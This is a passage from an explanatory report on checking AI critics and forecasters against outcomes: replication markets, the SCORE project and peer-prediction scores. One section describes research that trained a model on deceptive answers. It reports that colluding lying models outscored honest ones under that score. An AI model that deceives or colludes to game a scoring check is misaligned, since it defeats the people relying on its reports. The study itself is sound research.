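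Part of the task may have been easy. According to the list of campaigns, 13 were for physical products and 17 for apps and other software. In the 221 pairs with one of each, the physical product raised more money 192 times (87%). Someone who always picked the physical product in those pairs and tossed a coin for the other 214 would get about 69% right overall, slightly more than the best investor. That 69% is inflated because the rule was chosen after seeing the results, and recording forecasts in advance is meant to prevent this kind of hindsight. Gemini's 79% is still well above it, so its forecasts probably relied on more than backers' preference for physical products.

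The results also depend on what an investor wants from a ranking. The campaigns raised between $10 and $481,926, and two of them, a finger-worn computer controller and a modular vacuum cleaner, took 69% of the money. Csaszar and colleagues measured how much each evaluator's five favourites raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. Twelve evaluators scored above 83% and the rest scored below 50%. An evaluator could score above 83% only by picking both of the big winners, and below 50% only by missing at least one, so this divide depends on two campaigns. The managers scored 85% despite their poor ranking overall, while the best investor scored 50%.

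Recording the forecasts in advance did not rule out all leakage. The campaigns had already been running for at least two weeks, and three of them were due to close on November 1 or 2, while the forecasting was still going on. GPT-5 wrote the summaries from the live campaign pages, which would normally show the pledges so far. The researchers told it to omit those figures, but a high total, such as $400,000, might still have led it to describe a product more confidently. The human forecasters read the same summaries, so such hints would explain the models' lead only if the models were better at picking them up.

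Even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence of which of these firms will survive. Money pledged over a few weeks shows how much a product appeals to buyers, but a firm that prices a popular gadget below cost could raise a lot of money and then go bankrupt. Csaszar and colleagues call fundraising a meaningful but incomplete proxy for how a venture performs. The startup backtest used whether companies later raised funding or were sold, outcomes that are more closely tied to survival but take years to appear. Because the Kickstarter forecasts are in a public archive, someone could check in 2030 whether the rankings also predicted which firms still exist.

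Ranking also does not test calibration. An evaluator who expected every campaign to raise a million dollars could rank them in the same order as one who expected them all to fail, and both would get the same score. A test of calibration needs probabilities for a definite event, such as a campaign reaching its funding goal. Eleven of the 30 campaigns did, so a forecaster who gave each a 37% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.23, while one who gave each a 5% chance would have scored 0.33. The evaluators would also have needed the funding goals, which the summaries left out.

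### Research ideas before and after the work

Unlike a Kickstarter campaign, whose backers decide the outcome, a research idea has no outcome until somebody carries it out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to do this. Each received a random idea on a topic of their choice, without knowing whether a human expert or an AI system had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished ideas seems to have used the same projects.

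An earlier study had recorded experts' ratings of the written ideas before anyone knew the results. Because the ideas were assigned at random, the researchers carried out ones that reviewers disliked as well as ones they admired, which avoided selective labels. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and the 24 AI ideas.

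| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and these differences were statistically significant. It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better. When Si and colleagues averaged each idea's reviews, the human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant. It was significant on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but this overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

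The reviewers' comments suggest why the ratings fell. When experts had only a proposal, they often rated it on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once the results were in, almost every reviewer discussed them, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

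Some proposals also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One AI idea included having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer said could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model to rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas and from no human ideas, but the AI ideas' scores still fell further than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

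Reviewers judging proposals on paper should therefore ask separately how valuable a result would be and how likely the team is to get it. A single rating seems to capture mostly the value. For the AI ideas, excitement ratings from before and after the work had a moderate negative correlation, so an AI critic that learned to match the early ratings would have tended to favour ideas that were rated lower afterwards.

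The final measure was still expert review. The reviewers spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each project, and nobody checked whether other researchers later used the methods. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered the human ideas' ratings too, and three of the human ideas' four average ratings barely changed. The researchers also spent fewer hours on the AI ideas than on the human ones (94 on average, against 113), which may have lowered the AI ideas' ratings. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The drop in ratings could be quite different for newer systems or other fields.

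### From quick questions to slow ones

A critic can build a record on campaigns and short experiments within a year. It is harder to establish whether that record is any guide to the critic's accuracy on a ten-year programme, because the evidence takes ten years to collect. Some of the best evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and other well-informed people in 1988 and 1997. He asked them how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and secessions.

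The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts' Brier scores with the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened (%) | Stating the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
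| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse at longer horizons, but so does the score for stating the base rate, because more borders change in 25 years than in five. On borders, the forecasters beat the base-rate score by 0.03 at five years and 0.02 at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists only matched it at five years but beat it by 0.05 at 25. These results are impressive because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true base rates.

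Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than non-specialists at all three horizons, while specialists on borders had no advantage at any of them. This suggests that knowledge that helps with a five-year question can also help with a 25-year question on the same subject. A funder that chose a grant reviewer for its Kickstarter record would be assuming that skill also carries over from one subject to another, which these results don't support.

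The sample was also small and favourable to the forecasters. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three of the listed countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. Research projects may be less predictable than national borders, which rarely change.

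One feature of slow forecasts can be checked without waiting. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

**1 − (1 − f)ᵀ**

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance in each five-year period should therefore say 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave later figures that were too low, and the specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the correct ones. A tester could check an AI critic for the same mistake by asking for the chance that a company will fail within one year, two years and five years. The answers need not follow the formula exactly, since a company's risk may change as it grows, but if all three are nearly the same, they probably don't account for time at all.

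Older forecasts have been little help. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviews past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and finds that many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gives no standard of reliability, whereas a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so many correct predictions might only mean that the questions were easy.

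AI forecasters have no long-range record, because no model in wide use today has existed for even five years. The available results cover questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with market prices at different times before the outcome was known. Both the models and the market became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market at the longer horizons, but the market was more accurate near the end because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

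This is mildly encouraging for AI critics, since a proposal reviewer is always far from the outcome and rarely has breaking news to use. But the horizons are so short that one time band covers only the last three hours. A model that beats traders well before a market closes has shown that it can weigh the available information, but this doesn't show that it can predict what a research team will do in its fourth year.

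*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) checks scores against the base rate on 3,000 settled questions from the market site Polymarket. Comparisons between quick and slow questions need the same check. Suppose a critic scores 0.08 on one-year questions, where 10% of the events happen, and 0.20 on five-year questions, where 40% do. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.09 and 0.24, so the critic improves on it more on the slow questions, despite its worse score there.

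### Turning an objection into forecasts

Much ordinary criticism has the same fault as the 1964 weather forecast. "The timetable is unrealistic" gives no date, no probability and no definition of failure. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, tried a more precise kind of review, described in *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024). The federation recruited experts to assess five proposals in the life sciences, each for a five-year, $50 million project. The experts forecast whether each project would reach two milestones before 2031 if funded by 2025. They also predicted how a panel in 2032 would rate the scientific and social impact of each milestone. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also opened the resulting 30 questions to the public.

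The pilot produced 19 complete reviews. The experts' average forecasts ranged from 55% to 88% for the first milestones and from 34% to 47% for the more ambitious second ones. They mostly liked having to separate "can it occur?" from "will it matter?", a distinction that had been blurred in the early ratings of research ideas. But some felt they were guessing, because the proposals included so little detail about methods.

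Vague milestones caused another problem. One project planned to screen tens of thousands of genes for their effects on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and publish "promising new interactions". A reviewer complained that a team could technically meet a goal like this without achieving its purpose, and suggested splitting it into steps: build the gene library, check that the genes work in the test bacteria, screen them against 20 standard phages, then publish the results and share the library. Wu agrees that such loopholes distort the forecasts, because they make success more likely but less valuable. She recommends that funders not let applicants set the milestones alone, since applicants could gain by keeping them vague.

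The AI tool objected to the hospital-robot proposal because the dataset has no tampered readings and the project would not produce a result within nine months. A funder could split this objection in the same way. Suppose the project runs from January to September 2027. The table lists the objection as three forecasts, each of which applies only if the previous step succeeds. It also includes a second critic who is equally pessimistic for a different reason.

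| Forecast | Deadline | AI tool | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has a dataset with at least 1,000 tampered readings | 28 February | 60% | 95% |
| Its detector catches 80% of tampered readings in new data, with false alarms on at most 5% of the rest | 31 May | 50% | 90% |
| The detector runs on a working hospital robot for two weeks | 30 September | 40% | 14% |
| All three | 30 September | 12% | 12% |

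Multiplying each column gives both critics the same overall forecast, so the final result alone can't show which of them understood the project better. The February deadline is the first chance to tell them apart. If the team has a suitable dataset by then, the tool's Brier score for that step is 0.16 and the second critic's is 0.0025. If it does not, they score 0.36 and 0.90. One project proves little, but a funder that did this for 50 projects would learn within a few months whether the data problems the tool predicts tend to occur. It would also learn something about the critic's reasons, which a single forecast of failure doesn't test.

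The wording still needs care. The team could produce 1,000 tampered readings in an afternoon with a script that alters clean ones, so the funder has to decide in advance whether those count. The funder should also name the person who will settle each question and the evidence they will use. But the team should be free to choose its methods. The first forecast does not specify where the dataset must come from, because a team that finds a better source has solved the problem.

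Forecasts about later steps can be checked on fewer projects. If the tool's probabilities are right, only 30 of 100 such projects will reach the third step, and the other 70 won't show the funder whether the tool's forecasts about hospital trials were accurate. Funding decisions leave even more forecasts unchecked. The Federation of American Scientists does not award grants, so the forecasts in its pilot lapse for any proposal that nobody funded by 2025.

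Forecasts can also express advice, though they cannot fully test it. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) suggest asking for the probability of an outcome both with and without a grant, and note that only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored. To express its suggestion to work in simulation this way, the tool would give the chance that a hospital can use the detector by 2029 if the team keeps its hospital trial, and the chance if the team drops it. The two figures still show how much the tool predicts its advice will change that chance, and a successful simulation does not count as success if no hospital can use the result.

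Some objections are hard to express as forecasts. Open Philanthropy says that most forecasts in its grantmaking are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a decision are often impossible, or too much work, to define exactly. A reviewer who thinks hospitals don't need a tampering detector could forecast how many will buy one by 2030, but low sales might only mean that the price was too high. Wu and Dworkin propose having experts score the finished project to settle questions of impact, but a critic would then again be predicting a panel's opinion.

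## Forecasts of whether published findings replicate

An expert's score of a finished project is still an opinion, though a later one. A published finding can be tested more strictly by replication, in which another team repeats the study with new data to see whether the same effect appears. The result does not depend on what anyone thought of the original paper, and students can sometimes complete a replication in a semester. Expert groups, betting markets and machines have all forecast replications, so all three have a track record on real outcomes.

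### How a replication market works

The economist Robin Hanson first suggested markets on scientific studies in "Could gambling save science?", according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the usual contract, which pays $1 if a replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks the chance of success is 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to profit by buying at 50 cents or selling at 90. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. If trading ends at 62 cents, the market's forecast is 62%.

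A small market may not have a seller whenever someone wants to buy. The markets that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, analysed therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. If n is the number of success contracts sold minus the number of failure contracts sold, the standard formula is

**price = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−n/L))**

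The organisers choose L, and a larger L means it takes more money to move the price. Suppose L is 10 and the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who moves it to 70 cents buys about 8.5 contracts for $5.11. She makes $3.36 if the replication succeeds and loses the $5.11 if it fails. If she believes the chance of success is 70%, she expects to make 82 cents by stopping there, but only 54 cents by pushing the price to 80 cents. Each trader does best by moving the price to her own belief and no further, so the formula is a proper scoring rule in the form of a market.

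Real traders have limited money and may dislike risk, so a price is only roughly a probability. In Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, each trader had $50 to spread across replications of well-known psychology experiments. Traders could read the original articles and the replication plans, and had two weeks to trade. A replication succeeded if the effect went in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. The average price implied that 70% of the replications would succeed, and 57% did.

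The earlier markets were too optimistic by a similar amount, about 14 percentage points. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, their forecasts were right about 73% of the time on roughly 100 findings. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that 28 of the 31 findings forecast to fail did fail, but only 47 of the 72 forecast to succeed did. Prices were generally too high, so a finding had to look very weak to fall below 50 cents. That could explain the difference even if traders are no better at recognising bad studies than good ones. A higher cutoff would probably have made the forecasts of success more reliable and the forecasts of failure less so.

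Betting may add little to the accuracy of the forecasts. Participants stated their probabilities in a survey before trading. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that in the earlier projects the survey averages had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for the market prices.

### SCORE retests 274 claims

The largest test of such forecasts comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US military research agency DARPA began funding in 2019. The programme manager who conceived it wanted a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). The organisers took claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018 and asked people and machines to predict which claims would replicate.

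*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports retests of 274 of the claims, from 164 papers. Of these, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper equally lowers the figure to 49.3%. The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

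The organisers chose papers at random, but which ones got a replication depended on cost, available data and whether suitable researchers volunteered. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers and over a third of the finished ones. This is a mild case of selective labels, so SCORE provides less evidence about claims that are expensive to retest.

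The choice of criterion matters more. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous criterion pooled the new data with the original data, which already favoured the claim. Under the strictest, a replication succeeded only if the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A critic whose forecasts averaged 49% would look well calibrated by the usual criterion, far too optimistic by the strictest and too pessimistic by the most generous.

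A replication can fail even when the original finding was true. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and a wrong choice could hide a real effect. López-Nicolás (2026) points out in *Evaluation of replication success* that, with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether the finding replicated. Even a critic that knew which effects were real would therefore lose points on some forecasts.

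### Discussion groups and markets

Two teams collected human forecasts for SCORE. In the repliCATS project, participants judged a claim, discussed it in a group and judged it again, and the organisers combined the judgements mathematically. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, with money at stake. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the two projects, each of which covered about 3,000 papers. Most of those papers never had a replication study, so most of the market's contracts could not pay out on a result.

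Mody and colleagues scored both methods on 37 replications with samples large enough to give a fairly clear result. The table shows the median for each method, with the range in brackets. The first measure, often called AUC, is the chance that a claim that replicated received a higher forecast than one that did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Replicated claim ranked higher | Correct verdicts (%) |
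|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73 (68–76) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68 (59–78) |

One method gave correct verdicts on 73% of the claims and the other on 68%, a difference of two claims out of 37, which is too small a gap to prefer either method for accuracy. Both clearly beat guessing. The New York Times reports similar accuracy, about three-quarters, on 132 replications.

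The figures most often quoted for the human forecasters are higher. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78%, which match the tops of the two ranges. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, the repliCATS team had 38 ways of combining its participants' judgements. The one that does best on 37 outcomes will tend to do worse on the next 37.

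A simple rule can also do about as well as the experts. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a market opened at prices calculated from the original p-values alone. The opening prices correctly predicted whether a claim would replicate 76% of the time, and the final prices, after people had traded, 69%. The drop could easily be luck, but trading did not measurably improve accuracy. An AI critic that reads the whole paper should at least predict replication better than a rule based only on the p-value.

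### Machines trained on expert opinion

Three other SCORE teams built automated systems. One team filled a prediction market with bots, which are trained programs that buy and sell contracts on whether a finding will replicate (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023, *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*). Others analysed the text of papers or mapped how their claims relate to each other.

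Replication outcomes were scarce, so the teams designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but did not separate claims that replicated from claims that failed. Scores can easily match the distribution without separating the claims. Shuffling the experts' forecasts among 100 claims, for example, would keep the same mix of high and low numbers but make them useless for choosing between claims.

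A later test of a bot market had a similar problem. According to a review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, the bots priced all 30 test claims between about 62 and 76 cents, predicting that every one would replicate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports that markets with both bots and people mostly matched or beat the bots alone, but bots that predict success for every claim are easy to beat.

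These systems are weak evidence about current AI. Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, pointed out in an interview (Brown, 2026, *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*) that SCORE's machines used the leading methods of 2019, before large language models were in use. The Center still had unpublished SCORE results, so it used them to test newer systems.

### Three rounds of an open contest

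In the first round in October 2025, ten teams received 132 claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gives the example of a finding that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. Teams got details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method and train it on several hundred earlier replication outcomes. The outcomes for the 132 claims were not public, so no model could have read them.

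Every team did better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average, but worse than the 0.25 baseline from submitting 50% for all 132 claims.

The Center then released the answers for teams to learn from and ran two more rounds. The table uses each team's best set of forecasts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
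| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated (%) | 52 | 55 | 46 |
| Replicated, top-rated fifth (%) | about 4 points above bottom | 78 | 61 |
| Replicated, bottom-rated fifth (%) | – | 33 | 29 |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median chance of ranking a replicated claim above a failed one rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2. This was still below the 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasters, who assessed a different set of claims. According to the preprint, the best models matched or outperformed earlier attempts on the challenge's claims, depending on the comparison.

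In round 3, some teams went back to scoring worse than the baseline. The part of the Brier score that depends only on the base rate, b(1 − b), was almost the same in all three rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249), so the third set of claims was not inherently harder to score well on. Either the forecasts were worse at separating claims that replicated from claims that didn't, or their probabilities were less well calibrated.

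By a rough estimate, discrimination fell by about half from round 2 to round 3. The Center for Open Science calls the drop modest, and the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank only from 45 points to 32, but discrimination depends on squared distances from the base rate. Treating the middle three-fifths as one average group gives about 0.2 × 0.23² + 0.2 × 0.22², or 0.020, for round 2, and 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.17², or 0.010, for round 3.

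A perfectly calibrated team with that much discrimination would have scored about 0.239 in round 3. If its forecasts had all been nine percentage points too high, its score would have worsened by 0.008 to 0.247, barely better than saying 50% every time. The Center's target for a useful tool is 0.20, which requires discrimination of about 0.05 even with perfect calibration. A critic could reach that by splitting the claims into two equal groups, one that replicated 72% of the time and another that replicated 28%.

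### When the success rate changes

The Center suspects that the teams expected too many successes. They had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the first two rounds, and the rate then fell to 46%. The claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than the teams had predicted. The new claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour.

If successes and failures look the same to the critic in both groups, and only the success rate differs, there is a simple correction. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and

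**new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)**

A forecast of 70% that was right when 55% of claims replicated should fall to about 62% when 46% do. The change could be much larger for a grant funder. If a developer calibrates a critic on projects of which half succeed, and the funder uses it in a programme where one in ten does, a forecast of 70% should fall to 21%. The order of the proposals stays the same, so a funder that uses only the ranking would never notice the error, but one that funds everything above 60% would waste most of its money.

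The correction requires knowing the new success rate, and the contestants learned theirs only after submitting their forecasts. A funder starting a new programme won't know its success rate in advance either. The funder also can't assume that successes look the same in every field, since a small p-value may be good evidence in one and a sign of selective reporting in another. Even if the critic was well calibrated elsewhere, it is safer to check its first few dozen forecasts in the new programme before trusting its probabilities.

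### Forty-one claims and three tries

Luck may explain part of the decline. If the true replication rate had still been 55%, 19 or fewer of the 41 claims would have replicated, as happened here, about one time in six. Six of the 15 teams were new to the contest, which may also account for some of the poor scores.

Luck may also explain some of the successes. The rules of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* allowed each team three sets of forecasts per round and counted the best one. A critic that gives every claim either 30% or 70% and is on the right side 60% of the time has an expected Brier score of exactly 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. On 41 claims it would still beat 0.25 about half the time, and the best of three independent attempts would do so about seven times in eight. A real team's three sets probably resemble each other, which makes a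 lucky win less likely, but eight winners out of 15 is still weak evidence of skill.

Round 2 is much better evidence because it had three times as many claims and nearly all the models, not just each team's best, beat the baseline. The models had learned something about SCORE's claims, but it is less clear how much of that carried over to health behaviour.

### Replicating and mattering

A finding can replicate reliably and still be too trivial to fund, such as a survey result that taller people own longer trousers. Replication is also a contested sign of quality, as Hullman argued. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared measures of the repeatability of SCORE's claims with other possible signs of credibility, and the median absolute correlation was only 0.08. A critic that forecast replications perfectly would therefore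 tell a reader little about those other qualities, and a funder would still have to decide which true findings were worth having.

Replication forecasters also have an advantage over grant reviewers, because the study has already been done once and the paper reports its p-value and effect size. The hospital-robot team has only a plan. Entrants in the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will be closer to the reviewer's position. They will forecast the results of randomised trials in social science from the researchers' analysis plans, with no earlier result for the same study.

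## Markets and scoring rules that need no outcome

Some claims in a critique can never be checked against a result. If the hospital-robot team drops its hospital trial, for example, nobody will learn how it would have gone. For such cases, economists and computer scientists have designed scores that compare one person's report with other people's, and researchers have begun to apply these scores to language models.

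### Predicting the next reviewer

The simplest method is to reward people when their answers match. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. The drawback is that a less precise answer can be more likely to score. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

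A reviewer who is paid for matching a second reviewer has the same problem. Suppose she opens the robot team's dataset, sees that it contains no tampered readings, and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the second reviewer has noticed this. She is more likely to match if she says the dataset is fine.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps predict other independent reports. The organiser uses one reviewer's report to forecast what a second reviewer will say, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw in a proposal's dataset, and that reviewers report this kind of flaw in 10% of proposals, but in 40% of those where another reviewer has reported it. If she reports the flaw, the organiser forecasts a 40% chance that the second reviewer will report it too. If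 she says the dataset is fine, the forecast is about 7%. The real chance is 40%, so her expected Brier score is 0.24 if she is honest and 0.35 if she hides the flaw. Lower Brier scores are better, so she can expect a better score by being honest, even though the second reviewer will probably disagree with her.

The organiser has to know the 10% and the 40% in advance, which is rarely realistic. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Someone who has found the flaw takes this as a sign that others may have found it too, so she expects more people to report it than the rest of the group will predict. Lehmann notes that the original version needs a large group and a fixed list of possible answers, which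 rules it out for written reviews.

### A language model as the predictor

Language models make peer prediction possible for text because they can estimate how likely one passage is, given another. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, were the first to use them this way. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, one model (the source) answers a question and another (the target) answers it independently. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without having read the source's. The source's score is

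**log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)**

averaged over all the targets and experts.

Suppose a critic points out a specific flaw in a proposal, and after reading the criticism, the expert's estimate of the chance that a second reviewer will name the same flaw rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the second reviewer does name it, the critic earns log(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.69. Now suppose the critic says instead that the evaluation could be more thorough. Reviewers say this about nearly every proposal, so the expert puts the chance at 0.9 with or without the critic's comment, and the critic earns log 1, which is zero. A score based on matching would have favoured this second criticism, because the second reviewer is more likely to repeat it.

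If the second reviewer does not mention the specific flaw, the critic loses 0.56 points, since its score is log(0.4 ÷ 0.7). When the 60% estimate is right, a critic that reports the flaw still gains 0.19 on average. But a critic that reports the flaw without having found it loses 0.35 on average, because the second reviewer will mention it only about 17% of the time in that case.

Qiu and colleagues first used the score for training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. Training on the verdicts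 of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well.

The researchers also found that a weak expert was often better than a strong one at exposing deception. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a clever juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weaker juror has to rely on the witness, so the witness's honesty matters much more.

This has a drawback when the expert is strong. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for experts and AI judges of different sizes (in billions of parameters). The models giving the answers had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

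| Scoring method | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between scores and accuracy are always low when each answer is marked only right or wrong, and that the correlation is 0.50 when they compare each subject's average score with its average accuracy. Neither point explains the negative correlations. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so a funder would still need some outcomes.

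The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in the sciences, and in theory the method works better when starting beliefs are similar. The method did well on reasoning, but reviewing a grant proposal also takes knowledge of a field's habits, and the method may not do well on that.

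### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. It is also the equilibrium with the highest expected score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, so they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is.

Real critics learn from different sources, so a second theorem allows their priors to differ. It requires many participants and experts, whose beliefs must come from the same population and not be too far apart. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most the same factor. The theorem then requires about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts to guarantee with 95% probability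 that a liar gains at most 0.1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Fewer than 1,300 of each may well be enough in practice, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

Neither theorem covers participants who lie together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored lower than the honest models, but two or three liars scored higher. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four participants lied.

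### Scoring written reviews

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar score, called GEM, on actual reviews. Two reviews of the same paper share a topic, some technical terms and perhaps a writing style, all of which help predict one review from the other. GEM therefore first has a model rewrite both reviews in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the expert the paper's abstract from the start, so that a critic gets no credit for repeating it.

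One test used about 180 instructor-graded student reviews of 30 project proposals from a machine-learning course. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o as an AI judge. If the aim is to agree with an instructor, asking a model directly works at least as well as GEM or GEM-S.

GEM did better when the researchers altered reviews. They took 300 papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, altered one human review of each, and scored the altered review against another human review of the same paper. The table shows how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. A good score should fall in the first three rows and not rise in the last two.

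| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
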